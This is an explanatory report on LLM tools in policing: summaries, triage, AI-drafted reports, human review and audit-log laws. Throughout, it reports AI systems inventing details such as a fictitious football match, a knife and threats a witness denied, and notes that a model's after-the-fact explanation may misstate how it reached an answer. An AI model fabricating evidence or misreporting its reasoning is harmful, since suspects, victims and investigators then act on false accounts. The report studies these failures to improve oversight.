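A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A request for "the evidence that Liam took part", like a search built around one suspect, may produce a summary that leaves out the friend's message that "L never turned up", even when the tool has retrieved it. The summary may also report that a neighbour saw a man who looked like Liam but omit that she wasn't wearing her glasses. Checking the summary claim by claim would not reveal either omission.

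Small choices in the wording of a prompt also affect the answer. "Why did he run?" assumes that he ran, and a 100-word limit makes the model more likely to drop qualifications such as "the witness thought". Calder and colleagues note that prompt design affects both how accurate the output is and how well the model follows instructions. They add that the whole conversation affects the output, not just the last question. After ten questions about Liam, a request for "a summary of the case" may produce a summary of the case against him.

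Building fixed prompts into the tool can reduce variation between officers and makes the wording easier to test, but a slanted prompt will affect every case. An officer could also slant the output on purpose. Thorne describes a criminal investigation in which a Derbyshire detective is alleged to have done this.

A summary can be slanted even when its wording is neutral. Calder and colleagues cite research on care records in which summaries differed in emphasis depending on the person's gender. A force could check for this by changing only the names and pronouns in a test file and comparing the summaries.

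### Asking the model to explain itself

An officer who doubts a summary may ask the model why it left out the friend's message. The response might be that the message was unreliable because the sender was also a suspect. Thorne points out that such an explanation may not be a reliable record of how the model produced the original answer. The model generates the explanation like any other answer, without access to a log of its earlier calculations. The sender's reliability may have played no part in the omission, and the message may not have been among the passages the model received.

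Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is more informative than an explanation requested afterwards. But it can still leave out factors that affected the answer. A model might write at length about phone records without mentioning that the officer's wording had already pushed it towards Liam.

Changing the input gives better evidence of what affected a conclusion than the model's own explanation does. If the output cites the 9:52pm call as the basis for its conclusion, an officer or analyst can remove the call record and run the same prompt several times, since answers vary between runs. If the conclusion stays the same, the call was probably not essential to it. Checking whether the conclusion is right still requires the original material, because this test only shows which evidence affected the output.

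### How errors build up across steps

Suppose a fact passes through transcription, search, linking and summarising, and each step handles it correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four steps are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, or 81%

A summary with 20 such facts would then contain between three and four errors on average. If errors in different facts are also independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 2%.

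In practice, errors at different steps are seldom independent. A noisy recording, for example, may cause errors at several steps. When errors fall on the same facts, more of the other facts come through correctly. If each step in a four-step chain is right 95% of the time overall, the share of facts that come through correctly must lie between 80%, when no two steps fail on the same fact, and 95%, when all four fail on exactly the same facts. A supplier who quotes 95% for each step has therefore not shown that the finished summary is 95% accurate.

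Meaning can also shift gradually, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Interview | "He had something in his hand, might have been his phone." |
| Witness statement | He was holding an object, possibly a phone. |
| Case summary | The suspect was holding an unidentified object. |
| Handover note | The suspect may have been armed. |

An officer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every change, but comparing the handover note with the interview exposes the problem immediately.

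A participant in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe worried that in this kind of handover, the next officer receives the mistake as part of the case and it persists. Calder and colleagues write that an invented detail that reaches the sentencing court in a case summary may also feed into risk assessments, which influence the type of prison a person is sent to and later parole decisions.

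### Advice on what to do next

Officers may also ask an LLM about procedure, such as what to do at the scene of a domestic assault. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested such advice with 75 questions drawn from South Korean police manuals, 51 of them about investigation. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answered as if they were officers preparing for a shift. An LLM judge and police experts scored these answers, and reference answers taken from the manuals, from 1 to 5.

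| | Manual | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.88 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Logical correctness | 4.14 | 2.61 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

The models' answers were almost as readable as the manuals but much less accurate, so an officer couldn't judge the advice by how well it read. Some answers contained no factual errors but left out a required procedure or a warning about unlawful arrest, so an officer who followed them could act unlawfully.

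The models had no access to the manuals, so the test measured their recall of Korean police procedure. A RAG tool with the current manual would probably do better. The LLM judge had the manual's answer while scoring, which may have biased it toward that answer, and its scores agreed only moderately with the experts'. GPT-4 is also old by 2026 standards. The results are a good reason not to ask a general chatbot for local procedure, but they don't show how well a current model would advise an officer with the right documents available to it.

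### Narrative, timed points or quotations

The same evidence can leave a different impression depending on how a tool presents it. Here are three versions of the evidence about the van:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Liam Shaw arranged to meet an associate at a lockup and drove there in a white van at around 10pm. | Joins separate facts into a story that no source tells |
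| Time-stamped points | 9:07pm: 412 texts 730 about a van and a lockup. 9:52pm: 412 calls 905. Around 10pm: a witness sees a white van at Mill Lane. | Can still paraphrase wrongly or omit an event |
| Quotation with a link | "L's got the van, meet at the lockup at 10" (412 to 730, 9:07pm, link to message) | Can take words out of context |

A narrative is the quickest format to read and can help a new detective understand a complicated case. But it needs connecting words such as "then" and "because", and each one may add a claim about order or cause. The list of points in the second row leaves the detective to make those connections.

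Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI require features like this from suppliers, to make officers think about the output instead of just accepting it. They base this on the opinions of workshop participants, not on an experiment comparing how many errors officers caught in each form. Calder and colleagues go further and suggest asking why a tool can't present the relevant information in its raw form, since any rewriting involves some interpretation.

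Quotations are the most direct way to check the model's output, but only if ordinary software copies them from the source. If the model retypes a message, it may correct the spelling or drop a "not". The tool can prevent this by having the model return only a message number and then inserting the stored text. It should also show the messages before and after, because they may show that "I'm going to kill him" was not a serious threat.

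For a decision such as an arrest or a charge, the safest arrangement would be to put the quotations first and any narrative below them, with each sentence linked to the quotation it relies on. The tool could then flag or omit a sentence such as "Liam drove to the garages", which has no quotation to support it.

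## How the output steers investigators, and what human review catches

Links and quotations make an LLM's output easier to check, but an officer still has to check it. By then, the output may already have changed what the officer believes about the case and which evidence seems worth looking for.

### From a ranked list to a theory

A detective reads the items that a tool ranks first, forms a theory from them, and uses that theory to write the next query. Suppose the first search in the burglary case returns several messages about Liam Shaw. The detective includes Shaw's name in the second search, which returns more about him, and by the third search almost all the results are about him. Each query is reasonable, and the detective never decides to ignore the other suspects.

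Reading more about one person can make that person look guiltier even when the evidence is no stronger. Suppose a detective has read 60 messages about Liam and five about another suspect, Craig, and that 1 in 10 messages about either man sounds suspicious out of context. On average, the detective will have seen six suspicious-sounding messages about Liam and fewer than one about Craig.

expected number of suspicious messages about Liam = 60 × 0.1 = 6

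chance of seeing no suspicious messages about Craig = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

The detective will most likely find a handful of suspicious messages about Liam and none about Craig, although the underlying rate of such messages is the same for both. A tool could make this easier to notice by showing how many messages about each suspect the detective has opened.

The theory also affects what evidence detectives gather in person. They interview Liam's friends and collect footage from his street, while the cameras on Craig's street record over theirs. The new statements go into the same collection, so the next search finds even more about Liam.

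### Confirmation bias and tunnel vision

Detectives favoured evidence that fitted their theories long before they had search software. When this confirmation bias narrows a whole investigation to one suspect, researchers call it tunnel vision.

O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, gave participants a mock police file and asked some of them to name the likeliest culprit partway through. Those who did later remembered more of the facts that pointed to their suspect, and chose more lines of inquiry about that person, than participants who had not named anyone. The participants weren't detectives, and O'Brien did not test software. But an AI-generated summary that names a suspect in its first sentence could plausibly have a similar effect, because it encourages the reader to settle on a theory before seeing the rest of the evidence.

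Police trainees show a related bias when they judge how reliable evidence is. In *The "Elasticity" of Criminal Evidence* (2008), Ask, Rebelius and Granhag had 117 trainees read about a homicide with a suspect and then assess another piece of evidence. They considered it less reliable when it contradicted the case against the suspect. The difference was larger for witness evidence than for DNA, which leaves less room for interpretation. Phone messages leave plenty of room for interpretation, so a detective who suspects Liam could dismiss "L never turned up" as a joke, a lie or a reference to someone else.

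Even specialists can judge the same evidence differently after hearing something about the case. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners did not know they had judged the prints before. A colleague told them that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still called them a match. The sample is very small, but the comparison is unusually direct because each examiner's decision is compared with their own earlier one.

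All of this can happen even when the tool makes no errors. If a search accurately returns 20 messages about Liam, the detective may still give them too much weight and explain away another message that conflicts with them.

### Automation bias is a different problem

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A detective with no theory about the burglary shows it by accepting that the white van belongs to Craig just because the tool's output includes the claim. A detective who distrusts AI but already suspects Craig may accept the same claim through confirmation bias. The two biases can reinforce each other, as may have happened when West Midlands Police accepted the West Ham match that Copilot had invented, since the match fitted the force's existing view of the visiting fans.

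Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check suggestions that they believe come from AI. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables each from company reports. Above each table was a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

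Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the task's definitions. Those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Police reviewers may have a similar weakness. A wrong date is fairly easy to see once someone opens the source, but noticing the difference between hands on a neck and an attempt to strangle requires understanding why it matters.

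Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group flagged fewer errors, probably because rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The result points to a problem with form design more than it proves that extra effort makes people careless. If an officer can accept a lead with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, some officers will accept leads they doubt.

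Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so a supervisor couldn't have identified the missed errors by looking for rushed decisions.

These participants were not police officers, and the tables contained nothing about crime or suspects. Every participant saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made without one. It is most useful as evidence of which errors people miss and how the review task influences their answers.

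### Do drafting tools save time?

Most police experiments on reviewing LLM output concern tools that draft reports. The officer who edits such a draft usually attended the incident, so the task is very different from relying on a ranked list of strangers' messages. There is less direct evidence on triage. The tests of DF-graph and of expanded keyword lists involved eight and 20 professionals respectively, and measured how well they completed assigned tasks, not which leads they followed or abandoned in real cases.

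The best evidence on time savings comes from a randomised trial of Axon's Draft One, which writes a report from body-camera audio for an officer to edit. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use the tool or write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference between the groups in the time from opening a report to submitting it. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year produced the same result.

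Before the trial, reports in Manchester took about 55 minutes on average, though the time varied widely. Adams and colleagues designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it could have missed a smaller one. But it should easily have detected the 82% reduction that Axon advertised, which would have saved about 45 minutes per report.

Officers lost the time they saved on typing because they had to edit the drafts. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, they removed irrelevant information, corrected inaccuracies and added important facts the tool missed. Matthew Barter, a Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, said it was "just easier to type the report themselves".

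About half of the officers who used the tool still believed it had saved them time. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, discussed this in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of Just Science, a podcast for criminal justice professionals, and warned police chiefs not to treat staff enthusiasm as a measurement. Adams told Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that the 82% figure came from officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado.

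KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported a more favourable comparison from Fort Collins, where officers took an average of eight minutes to produce a report with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. This 65% saving is substantial but lower than the advertised 82%. It is unclear whether the two groups of reports covered similar incidents. If officers used the tool mainly for simple cases, part of the difference would have existed without it.

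Other forces had less success. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage tested Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the department's deputy chief as saying that the reports needed extra editing partly because the audio-based tool could not include things officers saw but didn't mention aloud. Manchester also decided against buying the tool. Adams said the quote for Draft One alone was about 11% of the department's budget after payroll.

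The effect on time depends on the case and the officer. In the Hertfordshire trial of an early version of ADA, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that investigations took 48 more minutes of administrative work with the tool, while calls that did not involve a crime took 12 more minutes. An officer with dyslexia reported saving a lot of time, but experienced writers tended to spend longer correcting the drafts. Some officers also said that taking fewer notes let them look at the witness and think about their next question.

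### Errors that survive review

The time spent on editing is harder to justify if officers miss mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo by the project's organiser for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. For example, they missed a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him.

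The memo gives no percentage for the missed errors. The exercise took place at a university, and none of the officers had training in editing AI text, so officers might do better in a department with good training. But the detail the reviewers overlooked matters, because a knife can affect both the charge and an officer's justification for using force.

The same project found a less obvious error in a report on an assault. The AI's input recorded that the victim was not taken to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Nothing in that sentence would look odd to a reader, who might reasonably infer that the injuries were minor.

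Some errors reverse what a witness said. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. In the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake by reviewing the footage. A supervisor who read only the draft would have had little reason to doubt it, because threats and firearms often appear together in police reports.

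Supervisors are often the next people to review a report. In a later experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years, to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One. The supervisors did not know which ones, and when asked to identify them, they did no better than chance.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate. The drop in accuracy scores was enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Yet they approved AI-assisted and conventional reports at the same rate. That rate was only about 22%, so they were clearly willing to reject reports.

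The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes the technology, interprets the scores as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by AI writing. The approval rates are less reassuring. The accuracy score also measures the supervisor's impression of a report's accuracy, not the number of errors in it. Accuracy was one of several scores, and the statistical evidence for a difference was only moderately strong (p = 0.038), so another experiment would need to confirm it.

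Better prose can hide these problems. Axon (2024) reports that Draft One narratives scored significantly higher than officers' own for terminology and coherence. This is compatible with the supervisors' doubts about accuracy, because a coherent account can still be false. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that the police report is often the only official account of an incident and influences decisions on detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. An error that the officer and supervisor miss may therefore affect several decisions before anyone compares the report with the recording.

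### What each reviewer can see

"An officer reviews the output" can describe very different checks, depending on who the reviewer is, when the review happens, which originals are available, how much time the reviewer has and whether the reviewer can reject the output.

| Reviewer | What the output can be compared with | What this reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who took the statement | Memory, notes and the recording | A plausible detail the officer no longer remembers clearly |
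| Witness | The witness's own memory | A changed word whose legal importance the witness doesn't know |
| Detective taking over the case | The sources the detective chooses to open | A relevant item that the summary never mentions |
| Supervisor | The finished report and perhaps the case file | An error that makes sense and fits the rest of the report |
| Prosecutor | The material that police send | A lead that police never found or followed |

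The timing of a review affects what the reviewer can recognise. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird note that finding an invented detail in a witness statement depends partly on the interviewer's memory. An officer who checks the draft straight after the interview might notice that it describes weather nobody mentioned, but a detective who receives the statement six months later would have to check the recording.

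The tool may also weaken the memory that officers need to review a report. On the Just Science podcast, Adams argued that officers remember an incident better when they write the report themselves than when they review someone else's text. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worried on the same programme that an officer might end up telling a court that the AI wrote the report and the officer merely signed it. Their argument is plausible, but the Manchester trial measured only time, so it does not show how much officers forgot.

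One Hertfordshire officer also said that writing a statement during an interview showed where to ask for more detail. If the draft appears only after the call, the officer may notice a gap too late. But other officers found that taking fewer notes left them free to think of better questions. A sensible compromise might be to let the tool record the words while the officer keeps a short list of unanswered questions.

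Approving a summary takes much less work than checking it. Suppose a one-page summary contains 30 factual claims. A supervisor can read it in two minutes and judge it clear, consistent and suitable for the file. Comparing each claim with its source, at one minute per claim, takes half an hour. A supervisor who receives ten such summaries in an eight-hour shift would need five hours to check them all. If the force allows only five minutes for each, the supervisor can approve the summaries but can't fully check them, even if the policy calls this checking.

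Reviewers with the power to reject a summary also need practical support to use it. A reviewer who finds a serious error should be able to stop the summary from going to other officers, return to the originals and correct any copies that have already circulated. If rejecting a summary means missing a deadline with no extra help, the reviewer has a strong reason to make a few edits and sign it.

When a tool searches or ranks messages, even a careful check of the flagged ones can't reveal relevant messages that the tool set aside. Human review can also add misses, as when junior reviewers in the legal document study rejected relevant documents. A detective could similarly dismiss a useful message that the tool had correctly flagged, especially if it contradicted the detective's theory.

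### What the November 2025 workshop recommended

Participants in the workshop on evaluating LLMs for policing discussed this kind of oversight at length. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, ran the workshop with the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office. Ogbonna and colleagues report that participants considered human review essential but doubted that simply having a "human in the loop" would work. One asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?"

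Participants wanted LLMs to flag and organise information while officers decided what it meant and what to do next. One suggested using the tool as "an information sieve". This division of work is reasonable, but a tool used this way also filters out information that officers never see, and they may have no control over what it omits.

The participants' preference for time-stamped points over polished narratives follows from the same idea. Ogbonna and colleagues call this deliberate friction, a design that requires some mental effort before the officer can rely on the output. The friction needs to make officers examine the evidence. A "Have you checked this?" box adds a click, and officers will soon learn to tick it automatically.

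The workshop report also recommends giving experienced officers priority access to the tools, because they know what to ask and are better able to recognise a strange answer. But in Hertfordshire, experienced writers saved the least time with ADA, while officers who struggled with writing seemed to benefit most. A force may therefore have to choose between giving the tool to the people who can best check its output and those who most want help. Pairing a less experienced user with an experienced reviewer could help, provided the reviewer has time.

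Experience is not complete protection either. The officers who missed the false knife were experienced, and so were the supervisors who approved AI-assisted reports they considered less accurate. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. It would make sense for training to include examples of fluent but false output, so that officers develop some scepticism before using the tool on a case.

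Finally, Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that officers periodically do the same tasks without an LLM. Participants feared that officers would lose skills and struggle if the system failed. Regular practice could also show what an officer finds in a small phone download before seeing the tool's ranking. The workshop did not test whether these recommendations reduced errors in investigations.

### Designing a better review

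A second reader who has not seen the tool's output can check it more independently than a colleague who receives the first officer's approved summary. The second reader would examine the same phone extract or interview and write down the main points before comparing them with the tool's version. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can make quality look higher than it is when both have seen the same machine suggestions. The fingerprint experiment supports withholding the first conclusion from the second reader for a similar reason.

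If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 9% of errors will get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer relies entirely on the first one's approval, 30% will still get through. Real reviewers will fall between these figures because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Reading every message twice is impractical on a phone with 100,000 of them, but a second reader could examine one crucial conversation or a random sample without seeing the tool's labels.

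A separate search for evidence favouring the suspect addresses confirmation bias more directly. O'Brien found that participants showed less bias after she asked them to consider why their theory might be wrong. Asking them to name other possible suspects did not have the same effect. In the burglary case, besides listing Craig as another possible suspect, the detective should therefore ask what would show that Liam was elsewhere, that L is another person or that the van at Mill Lane was not the one in the message.

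An officer can run this search with the same tool, but the tool will still miss some evidence. If it has failed to transcribe a voice note that supports Liam's alibi, a balanced query won't find it. The officer may also need to look at the original recording, contact a witness or obtain records from another source. These checks take time, so the best time to do them is before police take a step that would be hard to undo, such as arresting Liam or letting footage of other suspects be lost.

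Written reasons can help another officer understand why a detective followed or dropped a lead. A useful entry might read, "Not following the Mill Lane sighting because number-plate records place L's van elsewhere at 10pm." Another officer can check that claim, unlike an entry that says only "not relevant". The evidence that written reasons help is mostly indirect. Adams argues that writing forces people to think, and Quinn says that in intelligence work it makes them ask whether a claim came from direct observation or from one informant with an agenda.

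Beck and colleagues' result suggests asking officers for a reason whether they follow or reject a suggested lead. Requiring a reason only for rejecting a lead would encourage officers to accept it, while requiring one only for following it might encourage them to ignore it. Asking for a single sentence in either case would make the effort more equal. Officers could still paste in the same sentence every time, so supervisors would need to read some of the reasons and question the vague ones.

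Officers can also record their own account before they see the tool's version. Adams recommends starting with handwritten notes, an outline or a spoken account, having the LLM organise that material, and then editing every sentence. For triage, a detective could write down the main questions and plausible explanations before opening the ranked list. No trial has shown how much this would help police, but it would leave a record of at least one view of the case that the output had not influenced.

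A force can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in practice material. The FAS memo suggests using the kinds of error that AI tends to make, since obvious mistakes would be too easy to find. Axon already inserts errors into Draft One reports for officers to correct, but according to the memo, these may not resemble the tool's real mistakes. An officer who removes an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible error, such as a mention of a knife that wasn't there. For search tools, a force could give reviewers data from a practice phone, with known evidence among the items the tool has set aside, and check whether they find it.

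### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The case for using an LLM is much weaker if officers must check everything it produces. Suppose a detective needs four hours to read a case file, and a tool produces a summary with 60 claims. If the summary takes five minutes to read and each claim takes two minutes to check, the detective still saves almost two hours. But if the summary contains 120 claims, or each check takes four minutes, the saving disappears.

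Fully checking a triage tool's output would mean reading everything on the phone, which triage is meant to avoid. Even if police did read everything, the ranking could help them find urgent evidence sooner. The trials of report drafting can't show how much time this saves, because they compare editing a report with writing one, while a search tool may find messages that nobody would otherwise have had time to read.

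The answer for most cases is to match the checking to the consequences of being wrong. If the detective needs only ten of the 60 claims for a decision, checking those takes 20 minutes. A force could use a scale like this one:

| Decision | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Choose which messages to read first | Read the surrounding conversation and sample the set-aside pile |
| Ask a business to save camera footage | Open the source for the time and place |
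| Hand the case to another detective | Check names, dates, allegations and known gaps |
| Arrest someone or search a home | Check every claim relied on, look for contrary evidence and involve a second reader |
| Drop a suspect or close a line of inquiry | Check what the search covered, sample the unread material and record the reason |

The camera request needs little checking because a mistaken request usually wastes only a few minutes, while waiting could lose the footage. An arrest needs more checking because a false link can take away someone's freedom. But in dangerous cases, such as when a message suggests that someone has kidnapped a child, police may have to act on a quick check and continue checking while officers are on their way.

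Checks can match the stakes only if each new decision prompts a new check. A rough translation may be good enough for choosing which conversation to read first, but it may then be copied into a handover note and later into an application to search a home. Each use may look reasonable to the person making it, even though nobody has gone back to the original message. The officer responsible for the search should therefore check the translation against that message, even if colleagues have already approved documents that contain it.

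The decision to drop a lead needs the same care but is easy to overlook because nothing visible follows. An arrested suspect can object, and a lawyer can ask for the evidence. But if police stop looking at Craig because a search returned nothing about him, he has no reason to complain, and Liam may not know the search took place.

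## Keeping a record of what the model did

Suppose police drop Craig as a suspect because a search returned nothing about him. A year later, nobody can judge that decision without knowing what material the officer searched, what search terms they used, and what the software ranked too low to show. An audit trail records this information. West Midlands Police seem to have had no such record of the Copilot search that produced the invented West Ham football match.

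The tool should automatically log every search. If officers log searches only when they act on the results, the record will include the search that led to Liam's arrest but not the one that ended police interest in Craig.

### An example entry

In this invented example, a detective searches the phone ending 412, which belongs to one of Liam's friends. The software ranks the messages, and an LLM reads the top 20 and writes an answer. Police arrest Liam the next morning.

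| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Detective Constable 4471, 12 March 2026, 2:06pm | Who searched, and what did police know by then? |
| Legal purpose | Burglary inquiry; warrant covers the phone's messages | Could the officer lawfully search this material for this reason? |
| Collection | Extraction of phone 412, 41,200 messages, file hash 9f3a…; 37 voice notes not transcribed | What could the search have found? |
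| Prompt | "Find messages showing that Liam Shaw took part in the burglary" | Did the wording favour one answer? |
| Hidden instructions | Version 14: omit anything with confidence below 5 out of 10 | Did a rule the officer couldn't see remove anything? |
| Model and settings | Exact version of the search and writing models; top 20 messages | Which system produced the result? |
| Passages and ranks | "L's got the van" ranked 1st; "L never turned up" ranked 46th | What did the model receive, and what did it never receive? |
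| Output | "Liam Shaw had the van and arranged to meet at a lockup" | What did the detective read? |
| Human edits | "Liam Shaw" changed to "L, believed to be Liam Shaw" | Who wrote which words? |
| Action | Arrest on 13 March, after a check of number-plate records | What did police do, and what did they check first? |

A reviewer can now explain why the message "L never turned up" played no part in the arrest. It ranked 46th, probably because the prompt asked for signs of Liam's guilt, and the model received only the first 20 messages, so the detective didn't ignore it. The force can still ask why nobody ran a second search for evidence in Liam's favour.

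This explanation is possible only if the tool saves a rank or score for every message, including those below the cut-off. A log of the top 20 would not show whether the friend's message ranked 21st or 41,000th, or was missing from the collection.

The developer's hidden instructions, often called the system prompt, go to the model with every query and can filter out evidence without the officer knowing. Khatiwala and colleagues print theirs in full, and one line told GPT-4 to keep only items that it rated at least 5 out of 10 for confidence. An investigator who saw the resulting list but not that line could not tell that the model had dropped lower-rated items. Suppliers may want to keep such instructions secret, but a contract could require them to store every version for an auditor to read.

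The prompt field needs the whole conversation, because a neutral last question could make a search look fairer than it was.

The file hash shows which version of the collection the officer searched. The row codes in the phone study by Khatiwala and colleagues look like hashes but depend only on where an item is stored, so if someone altered a message, its code would stay the same. A police log needs both the location of each item and a hash of the file's contents.

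The action field is the hardest to automate because an arrest happens outside the software. The officer has to link the arrest record to the search, and can at the same time add the one-sentence reason for following or dropping the lead.

### Why running the search again is no substitute

A force could keep only the query and run it again if anyone asked. But LLM output varies between runs, so the second result may differ from what the officer saw. Suppose a tool asks a model to label every message, and 20 messages are borderline cases that the model flags in 70% of runs. The chance that two runs agree about any one of them is

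0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If the model's decisions are independent, the chance that the two runs agree about all 20 is

0.58^20 ≈ 0.00002, or about 1 in 54,000

Someone could then accuse a detective of ignoring a message that only the second run flagged. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the second run may miss a message the detective saw.

Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Setting it to zero reduces variation in the output but may not remove it, because a supplier's computers can round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together.

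The system also changes over time, and a trial may take place years after the search. Suppliers replace models, sometimes under the same product name, and may also rewrite the hidden instructions or replace the embedding model that ranks the passages. Detectives add new statements and phones to the collection.

A force that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy of the exact version it used. Running that copy fifty times could show whether the model usually leaves out the friend's message or did so by chance, but it couldn't establish what the detective read at 2:06pm on 12 March.

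### Access logs, the model's working and chain of custody

A supplier that advertises "full audit logging" may mean only an access log, which records who opened or searched which material and when. An access log would show that the detective searched phone 412 and could expose an officer who looked up a former partner, but it would not show why one message ranked first and another 46th.

A reviewer needs a record of the model's prompt, instructions, settings, passages, ranks and output. The tool should save any reasoning the model writes out as part of the output, but not as a substitute for the list of passages the model received.

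Chain of custody records who seized the phone, who extracted and held the data, and whether the file's hash stayed the same. A perfect chain of custody can show that the phone data are genuine even if the model's summary of them is wrong. A complete record of how the model produced that summary is little use if nobody can establish that the messages it read came from the right phone.

### What California and Utah require

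Two American states have passed laws on police reports written with AI. California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the more detailed. According to *California SB 524* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, each agency must have a policy that applies to any official report written fully or partly with AI. The report must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign it to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

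For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep an audit trail and the first draft, which the law defines as the initial version produced solely by AI. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used AI and any video or audio footage used. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement.

These duties cover only part of the example entry. An auditor could learn who used the tool and on which footage, and identify the edits by comparing the first draft with the signed report. But the law doesn't require the agency to record the prompt, the hidden instructions or the model version. If an officer generates three drafts before choosing one, the agency has to keep only the first.

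The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group quoted by KVPR (2025), objected that an earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required agencies to retain and label every draft, interim and final version. It said this would burden short-staffed forces and create broad liability. The Assembly also narrowed the audit-trail requirements, according to the California Legislature's (2025) bill analysis. The California Public Defenders Association, whose members would be among the main users of such records, sponsored the bill.

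SB 524 covers only software that drafts report narratives from body-worn or vehicle cameras, or from an officer's dictation. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's guide, notes that the law does not apply to every use of AI. The law does not cover a tool that ranks phone messages, even if the ranking leads directly to an arrest.

Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has been in force since 7 May 2025. It requires a disclaimer in any written "police report or other law enforcement record" created wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have read the document and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep drafts or an audit trail.

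Utah's law is, however, broader than California's in one respect. It requires each agency to have a policy stating which generative AI tools, including LLM search tools, its employees may use and for which tasks. A written summary that an officer saves from such a tool is probably a "law enforcement record" and so needs the disclaimer. But the law does not require anyone to keep a record of the search that produced the summary.

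A later bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made Utah agencies publish these policies and state which safeguard settings they required, left unused or let employees switch off. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House ended it by striking its enacting clause on 6 March 2026, according to *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

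### Logging duties in Europe and the UK

European and British logging duties come from data protection law and apply to personal data in automated police systems, whatever the software does with it. Article 25 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires logs when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases such data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

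The UK copied most of this into section 62 of its Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then removed the duty to log a justification. The government argued that someone who looks up data improperly is unlikely to record an honest reason. That is a fair point about catching misuse, but in triage a stated purpose also lets a reviewer check whether the query matched what the officer was trying to find.

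These laws apply to search, ranking and linking tools because an officer who uses one consults personal data and may combine it with other records. But they don't specifically require a log of the prompt, the rankings or the model version. They also don't settle whether a model that scans 100,000 messages carries out one consultation or 100,000. A force could therefore comply by keeping an ordinary access log and still be unable to work out why a detective saw one message and not another.

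| Law | Drafts to keep | What the log must identify | Does it reach search and ranking tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524 | First AI draft | User and any footage used | No |
| Utah SB 180 | None | No log required | Only through the agency's policy and disclaimers on written records |
| EU directive | None | Who used or received the data, when and why | Yes, for access to the data |
| UK Data Protection Act | None | Who used or received the data, and when | Yes, for access to the data |

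### Draft One and its missing drafts

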